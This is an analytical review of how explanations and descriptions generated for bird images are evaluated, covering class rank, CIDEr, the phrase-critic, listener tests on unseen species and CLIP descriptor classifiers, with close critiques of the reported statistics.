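Guessing would give an average class rank of 100.5, so the sentences from all five models convey a good deal about the species. But a text that identified the bird only as one of CUB's 25 warblers would also get a rank of 13 on average. In an earlier version of the paper, Hendricks and colleagues say that they aimed to explain classifications, not to rank species, and didn't expect a rank of one. The paper gives no median, top-*k* accuracy or confidence interval for class rank, so we cannot tell whether most sentences ranked near 13th or whether many ranked first and a few ranked very low.

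The four speakers that receive the picture cover every combination of label and reward. Among them, adding the label improves class rank by 6.7 places and adding the reward improves it by 4.6, each with or without the other, so the two effects seem independent.

The definition speaker never receives the photograph and writes one sentence per species, yet it comes second both on class rank and with the bird watchers. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that a good explanation depends on the picture. Among the speakers that have the label but not the reward, adding the photograph makes class rank worse, from 15.82 to 17.69. One likely reason is that some photographs show an unusual pose or a young bird, and a sentence about those details is less like what people typically write about the species.

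Hendricks and colleagues also trained a definition speaker with the reward. It differs from the full model only in not receiving the picture, and its class rank was 15.5, compared with 13.12 for the full model. The picture therefore improves the class rank by about 2.4 places. The other 85 of the 87 places between guessing and the full model can be gained from the label and the human sentences alone.

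The reward raised the definition speaker's CIDEr score from 43.8 to 51.7 and its class similarity from 42.60 to 48.8, but improved its class rank by only 0.3 places. This looks like the case Hendricks and colleagues had in mind when they introduced class rank, in which sentences become more like human sentences in general without pointing much more clearly to the right species.

The results look better under the sentence classifier, which is 59.13% accurate on the full model's sentences and 22.32% accurate on the description speaker's. Hendricks and colleagues say that its accuracy follows the same general trend as class rank but give no figures for the other three speakers. We can't tell how much of this gap comes from the label and how much comes from training against this same classifier.

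### METEOR and CIDEr as measures of image relevance

Hendricks and colleagues measure image relevance with METEOR and ordinary CIDEr, reasoning that a sentence is relevant if it mentions what people mentioned when describing the same photograph. By this standard, the definition speaker's sentences are more relevant than the description speaker's (43.8 against 42.0 on CIDEr), although only the description speaker received the photographs. The definition speaker with the reward scored 51.7, almost the same as the explanation-discriminative speaker, which has the reward and the picture but no label.

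This makes sense because birds of one species look so alike. If most photographs of cardinals show a red bird with a black face, a standard sentence about cardinals will match most of the human descriptions. It will score well for describing the typical cardinal and lose little when a particular cardinal looks different.

Barratt found a larger effect of the same kind. A text generator that received only the classifier's 200 class probabilities scored 68.3 on CIDEr, while one that received only the picture features scored 55.5. Barratt thinks the first generator probably memorised the best explanation for each class. If so, it was close to a definition speaker, yet it beat the ordinary captioner on a score that is supposed to measure relevance to the picture.

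Comparisons between the two papers are less reliable than comparisons within either. Barratt's captioner has essentially the same design and picture features as the 2016 description speaker, but its METEOR score is 32.2 instead of 27.7. The 4.5-point difference is three times the difference between the best and worst speakers in the 2016 table. The number of human sentences per picture may account for some of it, since Barratt describes ten and Hendricks and colleagues five, and a generated sentence is more likely to match one of ten. Two versions in Barratt's table have CIDEr scores below the 2016 model's 56.7, the captioner with 55.5 and the deepest network with 54.3, although Barratt writes that every version tested beat the 2016 model on METEOR and CIDEr.

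### Wording that annotators happened to use

Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to measure how human-like a sentence is, and they warn that the sentence closest to a typical human description is often not the one people choose as best. This matters more here than in ordinary captioning, because the people who wrote the bird sentences were only describing what a bird looked like, not explaining why it belonged to its species.

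The generated sentences also repeat stock phrases. Of the 16 that Barratt prints from four versions of the generator, ten begin with "this bird has wings that are", followed by a colour and then, usually, the colour of the belly. The sample sentences and diagram that Reed and colleagues gave the workers may have encouraged such phrases. A generator that learns a stock phrase matches many human sentences without mentioning anything unusual about the bird.

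Class rank cancels out phrases that people use for all species, but it is still sensitive to wording habits that differ between species. Suppose a few workers wrote most of the sentences for one sparrow and used the word "superciliary" for the stripe above the eye, while the workers who described a similar sparrow called it an eyebrow. Under CIDEr, "superciliary" would then identify the first sparrow, even though both birds have the stripe and the word would not help a reader with a field guide tell them apart.

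The problem also affects what the speaker learns. Sammani and Deligiannis object that generators trained on annotated explanations come to reflect what the annotators want.

### The bird watchers' rankings

Expert readers should be less sensitive to phrasing. Hendricks and colleagues had two experienced bird watchers rank the five speakers' sentences for each of 91 random test pictures by how well the sentences explained the classification. If the sentences were equally good, each speaker would average a rank of 3. The full model averaged 2.78 and the worst speaker 3.22.

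With so few rankings, these averages could easily differ by chance. The Friedman test checks whether average ranks differ by more than random ordering would produce. Its statistic is 8.5 if each bird watcher ranked all 91 pictures and we treat the 182 rankings as independent, or 4.2 if the two produced only 91 rankings between them. The paper's wording allows either reading. Both values are below 9.5, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The difference of 0.14 between the full model and the definition speaker is smaller than its standard error, which is 0.17 to 0.23.

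The paper prints all five speakers' texts for seven birds. For three of these, including the white-necked raven and the northern flicker, the definition and explanation-label speakers produced identical sentences. The paper does not explain how the bird watchers ranked identical sentences.

The rankings suggest that experts care more about the label than the reward. The three speakers with the label all averaged better than 3, and the two without it averaged worse. Adding the reward to the description speaker improved its class rank from 24.43 to 19.80, but its expert rank got slightly worse, from 3.11 to 3.22, a difference well within chance. If that difference is real, false details could be the reason, since a bird watcher can check an explanation against the photograph, which CIDEr does not use. For the bronzed cowbird, for example, the explanation-discriminative speaker wrote "a red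 eye and a white beak", while the full model correctly described the beak as black.

The bird watchers gave a single overall ranking, so even a clear result would not have shown how often the sentences were true. The test in which crowd workers chose between two photographs does not show this either, because a sentence with one false phrase can still fit the right photograph better than the wrong one.

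### The 2018 check against the photographs

In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues worried that if an attribute is common within a class, a speaker may learn to justify the class by mentioning it "without even looking at the image". They also thought that users would stop trusting a system whose explanations mention things that aren't there.

They drew 2,000 random test pictures and had the 2016 speaker write 100 sentences for each. As a baseline, they kept the most fluent sentence, meaning the one the speaker gave the highest probability. Three crowd workers then judged whether each phrase, such as "red beak", fitted the picture, and the phrase counted as correct if at least two said it did.

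By this test, 76.64% of the phrases from the baseline, which had come first on every measure in 2016, were correct, but only 52.10% of its sentences had no incorrect phrase. Workers may have wrongly marked a few phrases as incorrect because they missed a small detail such as eye colour, but that would hardly explain why 48% of the sentences failed.

About 77% of phrases were correct, but only 52% of sentences were entirely correct, which is roughly what one would expect when a sentence makes several claims. If each phrase independently had a 76.64% chance of being correct, a sentence with two phrases would be entirely correct 59% of the time, and one with three phrases 45% of the time.

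### The phrase-critic

In 2018, Hendricks and colleagues addressed this by leaving the speaker unchanged and choosing better among its 100 sentences. They built a separate network, the phrase-critic, to score how well a sentence fits the photograph. It works in four steps.

1. A program tags each word's part of speech and cuts the sentence into phrases that attach a property to a thing, such as "red beak" or "bird is black".
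2. A grounding model, a network that finds the part of a picture that a phrase refers to, draws a box for each phrase and gives a score for the match. This model came from earlier work and had learned from Visual Genome, a large collection of everyday pictures with labelled regions.
3. The critic takes all the phrases, the picture features inside their boxes and the match scores, and combines them into one number for the whole sentence.
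4. The program discards sentences that are not fluent enough and outputs the one with the highest critic score.

The critic is needed because raw match scores are not comparable. A correct "yellow belly" may get a much lower score than a correct "yellow eye", since the edges of a belly are harder to define. Discarding unfluent sentences is also necessary, because the program would otherwise favour sentences such as "This is a bird with a long neck, long neck, and red beak", which repeats a true phrase.

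To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues needed false sentences. Human sentences about other pictures worked badly, because they were often either obviously wrong or accidentally true. The researchers instead altered the correct sentences, making ten false versions for each picture by swapping colours, sizes or body parts. A "red head" could become a "black head", and a "yellow belly" a "yellow beak". For each pair of a true and a false sentence, the loss is

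max(0, score of the false sentence − score of the true sentence + 1)

If the true sentence scores 1.2 and the false one 0.9, the loss is 0.7, and training pushes the scores apart. The loss is zero once the true sentence scores at least 1 higher than the false one. Because the two sentences differ only in a few words, the critic has to learn to tell whether the beak in the picture is red.

| Rule for choosing among 100 sentences | Correct phrases | Entirely correct sentences |
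|---|---|---|
| Most fluent (baseline) | 76.64% | 52.10% |
| Best average match score from the grounding model | 76.32% | 49.85% |
| Phrase-critic | 77.96% | 61.97% |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's main text gives slightly different percentages for entirely correct sentences: 51.49%, 47.74% and 59.67%, in the same order.

The critic raised the share of entirely correct sentences by ten percentage points, about six times the standard error, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance. The grounding model alone did no better than choosing by fluency. It could find an eye but was poor at judging its colour, and it chose a sentence that gave an eared grebe both "a white eye and a red eye". The critic's gain seems to come from training on altered attributes.

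The gain in correct phrases is much smaller, at 1.3 points. *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) had reported 85% against 79% for an early version, but on only 100 pictures, so the larger test is more reliable.

Phrases barely improved while sentences improved a lot, which is odd. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that the critic does better on whole sentences because they trained it to compare whole sentences. Arithmetically, either the critic's wrong phrases are concentrated in fewer sentences, or its sentences contain fewer phrases and so have fewer chances to be wrong. The paper does not report the number of phrases per sentence. If the critic mostly chose sentences with fewer claims, the improvement would be less impressive.

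The critic still makes mistakes that a person would not. It accepted "red beak" for a northern flicker with a black beak because the bird was holding a red fruit. Its boxes contained the marked position of the beak in 95.88% of cases but that of the eye in only 56.72%, which is a weakness for species best distinguished by their eyes. The boxes still help readers see which part of the picture a phrase refers to. Crowd workers found explanations with boxes more informative than those without 41.9% of the time and equally informative 49.3% of the time.

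Hendricks and colleagues also used the critic to explain why a bird does not belong to a rival class. They took phrases that distinguish the rival, found the one that fitted the photograph worst and negated it. For a photograph of a crested auklet, the program's reason for ruling out the red-faced cormorant was that the bird lacked a long flat bill. These explanations depend on both the class and the picture by construction, but the paper gives only examples, with no human evaluation.

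### Why a false phrase can improve class retrieval

Class rank and similar tests do not detect these errors, and some errors even improve the score. A listener that reads only the text gives each text *t* and class *c* a score *S*(*t*, *c*). The photograph *x* does not appear in this score. The text that scores best for one downy woodpecker therefore scores best for every downy woodpecker, and a speaker trained only to maximise the score would end up writing one fixed sentence per species, like the definition speaker. Requiring the text to be true of the photograph leaves fewer texts to choose from, so

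highest *S*(*t*, *c*) among texts true of *x* ≤ highest *S*(*t*, *c*) among all texts

The two sides are equal only if at least one of the best texts for the species happens to be true of this bird.

A phrase that is false of the picture can identify the species better than a true one. The downy woodpecker without a red spot on its head is an example. If 40% of human sentences about the species mentioned a red spot, compared with 1% for the black-and-white warbler, a listener that starts with equal probabilities for the two species and reads "a red spot on its head" would give the woodpecker a probability of 0.40/(0.40 + 0.01), or 98%. If 30% of the sentences for each species mentioned a striped head, the true phrase "a black and white striped head" would leave the probability at 50%.

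In this case the 2016 explanation model's sentence mentioned the striped head and left out the spot, so the model does use the photograph. But the reward encourages mentioning the spot, and only the relevance loss counteracts this. That loss is a weak safeguard because it is also based on human sentences about a species in which the spot is common.

Not every false phrase raises the class-retrieval score. In an example from the 2017 abstract, the 2016 speaker mentioned an orange beak for a pigeon guillemot whose beak is black. If few people mention orange beaks when they describe guillemots, this error lowers the score, and the listener test detects it. The test misses errors that are false of the pictured bird but true of its species. The 2018 paper does not count these separately from its other wrong phrases, so we do not know how common they are.

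Image relevance therefore needs its own measure, one that uses the photograph. That measure can't replace the listener test, because a sentence can be true without identifying the species. "This is a bird" is true of every picture in CUB. The 2018 paper has the opposite gap from the 2016 one, since it reports no class rank for the sentences that the critic chose. The published figures therefore don't show whether those sentences are less specific to the species than the baseline's.

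The tester should also take both measurements on the same texts. Suppose a listener identifies the species from 59.13% of a speaker's sentences, and 52.10% of the speaker's sentences are entirely true. The share that are entirely true and also identify the species could be anywhere from 11% to 52%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. These percentages come from different samples of the 2016 speaker's output, so the actual share for that speaker is unknown.

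In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues used a reimplementation of the 2016 model to study how wrong explanations affect people who identify birds with the help of an AI. They counted an explanation as correct if it agreed with the All About Birds description of the predicted species. By that definition, an explanation that mentions a red spot would be correct for any downy woodpecker, even one without the spot. "Correct" therefore means relevant to the class here, although a reader might take it to mean true of the picture.

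In that study, the 28 participants who knew less about birds named the right species 48.81% of the time when the explanation was correct and 42.86% when it was not. Each of them saw six birds with each kind of explanation, which gives 82 and 72 right answers out of 168. The difference is in the expected direction but only slightly larger than its standard error. To find out whether false statements about the photograph mislead people, someone would have to sort the explanations again by comparing each phrase with the picture.

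A program could do some of this sorting. On FOIL, a set of captions for everyday photographs in which some captions contain exactly one wrong word, the phrase-critic classified 87.00% of captions correctly, compared with 64.14% for the best earlier system and 56.68% for the grounding model alone. But a critic that was used to choose the sentences should not also be used to score them, for the same reason that the sentence classifier was an unfair measure in 2016. The 2018 paper avoided this problem by having people make the final judgement.

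## Fluent descriptions that fail to identify the class

The 2016 speaker learned from human sentences about every species it later explained. Noble and Ilinykh withheld those sentences for 20 species at a time, so their speaker learned about these species only from labeled photographs. A listener trained without any photographs of the 20 species then used one sentence about each to classify photographs of them. The speaker's sentences overlapped a good deal with human ones, but the listener identified the right species less than half as often with them as with human sentences. With some versions of the speaker, the listener did no better than guessing.

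### The speaker

Noble and Ilinykh divided CUB into 180 "seen" species and 20 "unseen" ones. They repeated the experiment with five different sets of 20 unseen species, in case one set was unusually easy or hard. In each round, the speaker trained on 8,482 photographs of seen species, each with ten human-written sentences, and 948 photographs of unseen species, about 47 per species, each labelled only with the species name.

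The speaker consists of a classifier and a text generator. The classifier learns a vector of 512 numbers for each species. To classify a photograph, it scores each species by combining the photograph's features with that species' vector.

The text generator is a transformer that describes a species in general, not a particular photograph. Noble and Ilinykh tried three ways of representing the species. The first is the class vector, which they call a prototype. The second is an exemplar, the features of the training photograph that the classifier most confidently assigns to the species. The third joins the two. The names come from psychology. According to prototype theory, people compare things with an abstract ideal of a category, while according to exemplar theory they compare them with a typical member.

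They also tried two ways of turning the generator's word probabilities into sentences, beam search and nucleus sampling. Beam search keeps a few of the most probable unfinished sentences at each step and outputs the most probable finished one. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed that beam search tends to produce bland and repetitive text, even with a good language model, and proposed nucleus sampling instead. At each step, nucleus sampling takes the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value *p*, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and uses them to draw a word at random.

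Suppose the next word is a colour, and the generator gives "white" a probability of 0.5, "black" 0.3 and "red" 0.12, with the rest spread over many other words. Beam search would usually write "white". Nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 draws from only these three words, so it would write "red" with a probability of 0.12/0.92, or about 13%. This is useful if the bird is red, but harmful if "red" was a candidate only because the generator's prediction was uncertain.

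### The listener

The listener has its own classifier, trained on pictures of the familiar species, and a second part that uses BERT, a language model that converts text into numbers, to turn a sentence into a class vector. Noble and Ilinykh first trained BERT further to name the familiar species from human sentences, because this clearly helped the listener with human descriptions. A single layer then maps BERT's 768 numbers for a sentence to the 512 numbers in a class vector.

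To train this layer, they compared the vector *v̂* computed from a sentence with a class vector *v*. Half the time *v* belonged to the right species and half the time to a randomly chosen wrong one. The loss is

1 − cos(v̂, v) for the right species

max(0, cos(v̂, v) − 0.1) for a wrong species

where cos is the cosine, as in CIDEr. At a cosine of 0.8, the loss is 0.2 if the species is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. The allowance of 0.1 lets species that look somewhat alike have somewhat similar vectors.

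For the test, the listener computes a vector from one sentence about each new species, adds these 20 vectors to the 180 it learned from pictures, and classifies photographs among all 200. A good sentence produces roughly the vector that pictures of the species would have produced. One possible weakness is that the loss depends only on a vector's direction, while the classifier also responds to its length. A sentence could therefore produce a vector with the right direction but an unsuitable length, which could hurt results for both human and generated text.

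### Results on the new species

The table shows the results for photographs of the new species, averaged over the five rounds. For the human text, Noble and Ilinykh drew one sentence per species at random.

| Text | CIDEr | Mean rank | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 30 | 19.1% | 44.1% |
| Exemplar, beam search | 1.92 | 46 | 8.6% | 25.1% |
| Exemplar, nucleus sampling | 1.42 | 70 | 6.8% | 18.3% |
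| Prototype, beam search | 1.80 | 73 | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Prototype, nucleus sampling | 1.48 | 75 | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| Both, beam search | 1.83 | 94 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Both, nucleus sampling | 1.40 | 111 | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Guessing | – | 100.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Given a single sentence written by a person who was not trying to identify the species, the listener named the correct species out of 200 for 19.1% of photographs, so it can get some information from text. With the best generated text, it was correct for 8.6%, although this figure had a spread of 5.8 points between rounds.

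Even the 8.6% overstates how well the best speaker did. Noble and Ilinykh also report the listener's loss, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right species. The loss was 4.17 with human text but 5.28 with the best generated text, about the same as if the listener had given all 200 species equal probability (ln 200, or 5.30). The ranks can still be well above chance because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the listener gives the right species a probability of 10% for one photograph and 0.025% for another, its average loss is also about 5.3. The generated sentences evidently helped with some photographs and badly misled the listener on others.

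The speaker that received both representations shows most clearly that text can overlap heavily with human descriptions and still give little information about the species. With beam search it had the second-highest CIDEr score of the six versions, 1.83, but its mean rank was 94 and it never led the listener to the right species. The paper's appendix prints its text for 20 species, and nearly every one gets the sentence "this bird has wings that are black and white belly", including the orange Baltimore oriole and the red vermilion flycatcher. If all 20 new species have the same description, they have the same vector and tie on every photograph, so top-1 accuracy cannot exceed 5%.

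Over the six versions, the rank correlation between CIDEr and the listener's mean rank is 0.49, counting a lower mean rank as better. The CIDEr scores average over descriptions of all 200 species, including 180 for which the speaker had human sentences, while the listener's results cover only the 20 new ones. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from speakers that describe familiar species well and new ones badly. That explanation doesn't apply to a speaker that writes one sentence for everything, since its CIDEr score must come from phrases that suit birds in general. Noble and Ilinykh also used CIDEr with beam search to decide which version of each speaker to keep during training, which may have favoured such phrases.

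The researchers were surprised that the exemplar did best, because the task was meant to test knowledge of a whole category and an exemplar represents a particular picture. One likely reason is that an exemplar consists of ordinary picture features, similar to those of other birds, whereas the prototype of a new species is a vector that the text generator never learned to describe. The classifier may still be able to use that vector well. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) found a similar gap in newer models that generate both images and text. After training on portraits of invented people, the models could draw a person correctly from the name alone, but when asked to describe the same person's eye colour, hair and accessories, they were right only about 20% of the time, barely better than guessing.

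### A score for distinctive phrases

To check whether the speakers wrote safe phrases, Noble and Ilinykh defined a discriminativity score. They split each description into phrases made up of a noun and its adjectives, and gave each phrase *x* the score

exp(H(Y) − H(Y | x))

Here *Y* is the species and *H* is entropy, −Σ p ln p, a measure of uncertainty. The exponential of an entropy is the number of equally likely species that would give the same uncertainty. That number is 200 before the listener reads the phrase, and the score is 200 divided by the number afterward. "Long curved bill" scores 22.9 because it leaves about 9 equally likely species, while "short pointy bill" leaves about 69 and scores 2.9. Scores range from 1, for a phrase that people use equally for all species, to 200, for a phrase that they use for only one.

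Nucleus sampling produced far more distinctive phrases than beam search. The average phrase scored between 5.1 and 5.5, compared with 1.6 to 2.0 for beam search, and the most distinctive phrase in each description averaged 12 to 13, compared with 2.3 to 3.3. Even so, the listener did worse with nucleus-sampled text from the exemplar speaker, at a mean rank of 70 instead of 46. With the prototype speaker, the two methods performed almost equally. Noble and Ilinykh interpret nucleus sampling's slightly higher accuracy there as a sign that diversity helps, but the differences of about 1.5 points are smaller than the spread between rounds.

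Part of the problem is that the score doesn't take into account which species the speaker was describing. "Red belly" gets the same score in a description of a vermilion flycatcher as in a description of a sparrow, where it would lead the listener to the wrong bird. For example, people might use a phrase only for nine species, and equally often for each. If the target is one of the nine, the phrase raises its probability from 0.5% to 11%. If not, the probability drops to zero. The score is 22 in both cases. A better measure would be the change in the probability of the right species.

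The score also overrates rare phrases. If a phrase occurs *n* times in the human descriptions used to compute the score, it can apply to at most *n* species there, so it scores at least 200/*n*. A phrase that occurs five times scores at least 40, even if people used it for five unrelated birds. Random sampling produces more unusual word combinations than beam search does, so its higher score may partly reflect the rarity of those combinations.

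### Unfamiliar wording or wrong phrases

Noble and Ilinykh suspect that the nucleus text contains useful phrases but puts them in sentences unlike those the listener trained on. Some of the text is odd, such as "a long black bill head". The phrases may instead be distinctive but wrong. For example, the human sentence for the Philadelphia vireo mentions a yellow belly, breast and throat. A nucleus-sampled description calls the bird "mostly black", and with this text the right species had a mean rank of 132.

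The appendix offers some evidence that the listener is sensitive to the form of a description. For five of the ten new species shown, the exemplar and prototype speakers wrote the same sentence with beam search, except that only the prototype speaker's version ends with a full stop. The right species ranked worse without the full stop each time, and its average rank was 120 without it and 52 with it. For the sage thrasher, the mean rank was 192.5 without it and 4.2 with it. The two speakers' descriptions of the other 19 new species also differed, but those species can change the right one's rank by at most 19 places. If the same listener read both versions and the figures are in the right rows, omitting a full stop can make the right species rank much worse.

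The appendix disagrees with the main results, though, which is reason to doubt the figures. Over the appendix's ten new species, the exemplar speaker's beam text has a mean rank of 127, worse than guessing, and its nucleus text has a mean rank of 34, the same as the human sentences. This reverses the order in the table above, and the choice of examples probably doesn't explain it. All ten species come from the first round, and even if the other ten in that round had always ranked first, the round's mean rank for beam text would be 64. Five rounds with an average of 46 and a standard deviation of 9 could hardly include such a value.

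The appendix also reports a top-1 accuracy of 66.7% on the Philadelphia vireo for the speaker with both representations and beam search, but the table reports 0.0% in every round. Either the two sets of figures come from different runs or one of them contains errors, so the finding that beam search worked best for the listener is much less secure than it looks.

Newer work suggests that both wording and false details matter. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) used CLIP to rank 5,000 everyday photographs by how well they fitted a description. Human captions gave the right photograph a mean rank of 26.8. When a language model made the captions wordier without adding information, the mean rank worsened to 34.2. Kapur and colleagues think this may be because CLIP's training data included the original captions, which would mean that CLIP did better with familiar wording.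 Captions that combined the details from five people's descriptions of the same photograph gave a much better mean rank of 12.2.

They then took 37 of these combined captions, all checked for accuracy, and had the language model write three versions of each with one detail made false. The mean rank worsened from 17.05 to 30.91. A false detail can make a caption more specific, but here the loss from no longer matching the right photograph was larger. The language model did not choose the false details for being distinctive, so some false phrases may still help, as the red spot on the downy woodpecker can.

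Training the listener on the speaker's own text also removes the problem of unfamiliar wording. *Generating Coherent and Informative Descriptions for Groups of Visual Objects and Categories* (Attari, Schlangen and colleagues, 2022) did this with CUB. It extends the subtraction of Vedantam and colleagues from single pictures to groups. For each word, the method averages the log-probabilities over three pictures of the target species and subtracts (1 − λ) times the average over four pictures of a similar species. A BERT classifier trained on text from the same method then predicted the species.

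| Text from a transformer captioner | CIDEr | Species named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One picture | 77.4 | 23.6% |
| Three pictures | 79.5 | 29.5% |
| Three pictures and a rival, λ = 0.5 | 88.9 | 36.9% |
| Three pictures and a rival, λ = 0.3 | 83.8 | 42.7% |

More discriminative text helped this listener, which fits the idea that distinctive phrases work once the listener has been trained on the wording. But the speaker also had an easier task, because it had trained on human sentences about the species it described. Training the listener on generated text also brings back the risk of a private code, so the 42.7% does not measure how well the text would work for a person.

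CIDEr and the listener's accuracy both rise from the first row to the third, but then CIDEr falls while accuracy continues to rise. Choosing λ by CIDEr would have meant picking 0.5 and losing almost six points of accuracy. With an older LSTM captioner, both measures were highest at 0.3.

Testing the two explanations directly would take fairly little work. Someone could rewrite the nucleus text in the style of the human sentences, without changing its description of the bird, and see whether the listener improves. People could also compare the distinctive phrases with photographs of the species to count how many are wrong.

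### Accuracy on the familiar species

Noble and Ilinykh also tested the listener on photographs of the 180 familiar species, and the generated text seemed to do better than the human text. Top-1 accuracy was 43.7% with the best generated text and 36.4% with human text. However, generated text gave a lower top-5 accuracy (74.1%, compared with 75.1% for human text) and a worse mean rank (6, compared with 5).

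They suggest that the listener may rely on common features and accidental correlations, which the simpler generated text supplies, or that the human sentences may be less informative than expected because people leave out what they assume readers already know.

According to the paper's appendix, the listener learned the familiar species from photographs, and the text supplied vectors only for the 20 new ones. This contradicts both readings, which assume that the listener used descriptions of the familiar species during the test. The difference of 7.3 points must then come from how the new species competed with the familiar ones. A good description of a new warbler gives the listener a good vector for it, so the listener will sometimes assign photographs of a similar familiar warbler to the new species. A poor description produces a vector that matches few photographs of any species, so it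 causes fewer of these errors.

Earlier research gives this explanation only partial support. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) tested five classifiers on CUB with 150 familiar species and 50 new ones, which the classifiers knew only from lists of attributes. Adding the new species to the possible answers lowered accuracy on the familiar ones by at most one percentage point. Accuracy on the new species fell far more when the familiar ones were added, from 54.4% to 13.2% with the best method.

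Those classifiers therefore rarely chose new species, and a loss of seven points would be surprising. But Noble and Ilinykh's listener was less biased towards familiar species. With human text, it named new species correctly about half as often as familiar ones (19.1% and 36.4%), whereas the best classifier that Chao and colleagues tested did so less than a fifth as often (13.2% and 72.0%). A model that correctly names new species more often can also be expected to mistake other species for them more often.

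Competition could also explain why the mean rank did not improve when top-1 accuracy did. If the generated sentences for the new species are nearly identical, their vectors will be too, so whenever one of these species outranks the correct one, most of the others will as well. If this happened for 5% of the photographs, it would add about one place to the mean rank but lower top-1 accuracy by at most five points.

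Removing the 20 new species from the list and measuring accuracy on the familiar ones again would check this. If both conditions use the same listener, the two results must then be equal, and the drop from that accuracy when the new species are included would show how strongly each set competes with the familiar ones. Until someone does this, the 43.7% is not evidence that generated descriptions are better than human ones.

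### Caption scores and human listeners

The largest recent comparison between text scores and communicative success used people as listeners. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, asked eight models to describe one marked object in each of 1,485 photographs so that a person could find it. Each model received either a standard instruction or one that also asked for a brief description. People then saw the photograph without the mark and tried to click on the described object.

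| Speaker | CIDEr | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| Human, spoken | 112.04 | 92.2% |
| CogVLM-Grounding, standard | 41.62 | 26.7% |
| CogVLM-Grounding, brief | 41.41 | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o, brief | 8.17 | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 0.03 | 59.8% |

CIDEr correctly ranked human speech highest but ranked the models in almost the reverse of the correct order. Over all 16 combinations of model and instruction, the rank correlation between CIDEr and how often people found the object is −0.71. A large part of the reason is that the human reference texts are short, so a long description overlaps little with them even if it contains everything a listener needs. Ma and colleagues found that about 90% of the words in GPT-4o's standard descriptions were irrelevant to finding the object. Asking GPT-4o to be brief raised its CIDEr score, but people then found the object less often.

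The effect of length on specificity varies. When Kapur and colleagues asked a smaller version of GPT-4o to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became slightly more specific according to CLIP, but descriptions limited to 200 characters were less specific than the concise ones. A tester can't infer how informative a text is from its length or its CIDEr score.

Ma and colleagues also let their listeners answer that several objects fitted or that none did, which helps to separate vague text from wrong text. For CogVLM-Grounding with the standard instruction, people said several objects fitted in 47% of cases and none in 23%. For another model, GLaMM, they found no match in 74%. Both models score badly, but CogVLM-Grounding mainly needs to add distinguishing details, while GLaMM needs to describe the right object. Noble and Ilinykh's listener had to rank all 200 species for every text,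 so its results can't show which of these problems a speaker had.

*CapProbe* (2026) gives a program a similar option. It tests captions with multiple-choice questions, much as *CapRL* does, but includes "Uncertain" among the choices. Many uncertain answers suggest the caption leaves things out, and many wrong ones suggest it contains errors. According to the paper, neither pattern is conclusive, because a cautious reader may choose "Uncertain" even when the caption contains enough information, and a lucky guess can hide an omission.

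## Checking that the score comes from the description

A text can fail a listener test because it is vague, like "a bird with wings". It can also pass for reasons unrelated to how well it describes the image. The text may contain the class name, the listener may have helped to train the speaker, or the listener may recognise the species from a stock phrase. To check for such a shortcut, the tester repeats the test with one change that blocks it.

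### Class names in the text

The 2016 speaker from Hendricks and colleagues begins each explanation with the class name, as in "This is a Kentucky warbler because…", so a tester has to delete everything up to "because". The rest of the sentence can also leak part of the name. If it contains "warbler", only 25 of CUB's 200 species remain, and a random guess among them is right 4% of the time instead of 0.5%.

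Experiments with CLIP, which scores how well a text matches a picture, show how much a name can contribute. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, wanted a picture classifier whose decisions people could read. They asked GPT-3, a language model that had learned only from text, which features are useful for recognising each class in a photo. For a class *c*, its answers form a set of phrases *D*(*c*), called descriptors. The score of the class for a picture *x* is

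s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x)

where the sum runs over the descriptors *d*, and φ(d, x) is CLIP's match between a descriptor and the picture. The class with the highest score wins. The descriptors also serve as the explanation, because a reader can check which of them matched the picture.

However, Menon and Vondrick put the class name in front of each descriptor they gave CLIP, as in "mouse, which has a long tail", because a long tail on a mouse is shorter than a short tail on an elephant. This raised accuracy compared with class names alone, by 3.2 to 4.5 percentage points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 everyday classes, and by 0.4 to 1.8 points on CUB. These gains don't show that CLIP recognised the described features, because the text also included the class name.

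In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed the class name. They used a small version of CLIP on ImageNet, where random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy.

| Text for each class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name | 55.3% |
| Class name with GPT-3's descriptors | 59.5% |
| GPT-3's descriptors without the name | 15.5% |
| Five descriptors from the same pool, chosen with pictures | 19.4% |
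| Five attributes from a larger pool, chosen with pictures | 23.8% |

The descriptors alone score far better than guessing, so they contain some information about the class. But adding them to the class name raises the score by only four points.

Gare and colleagues blame the way GPT-3 wrote the descriptors, using the class name but no pictures. It described strawberries as red, for example, which is misleading when the pictures are colourless line drawings. For the class "Vespa", a scooter in ImageNet, it described a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. For the last two rows of the table, they used CLIP to score every phrase in a pool against labelled training pictures, and kept the five phrases that best indicated each class.

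Their figures only partly support their conclusion that the method of selection matters and the vocabulary does not. Using pictures to choose from the same pool recovered 3.9 of the 44 points lost. When they removed the limit of five and used 16 labelled pictures per class, the larger pool reached 45.5% but GPT-3's pool only 18.1%, so the vocabulary made a difference of 27 points. The lists that reached 45.5% are also too long to read as descriptions.

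The loss is usually just as large on groups of similar classes. Baron and colleagues also removed the names from descriptions for five datasets besides CUB. The table gives the results for the largest CLIP model they tried. The short phrases follow Menon and Vondrick's style, each with one part and one attribute.

| Pictures of | Names only | Names and sentences | Sentences only | Short phrases only |
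|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 65.6% | 72.6% | 26.5% | 5.5% |
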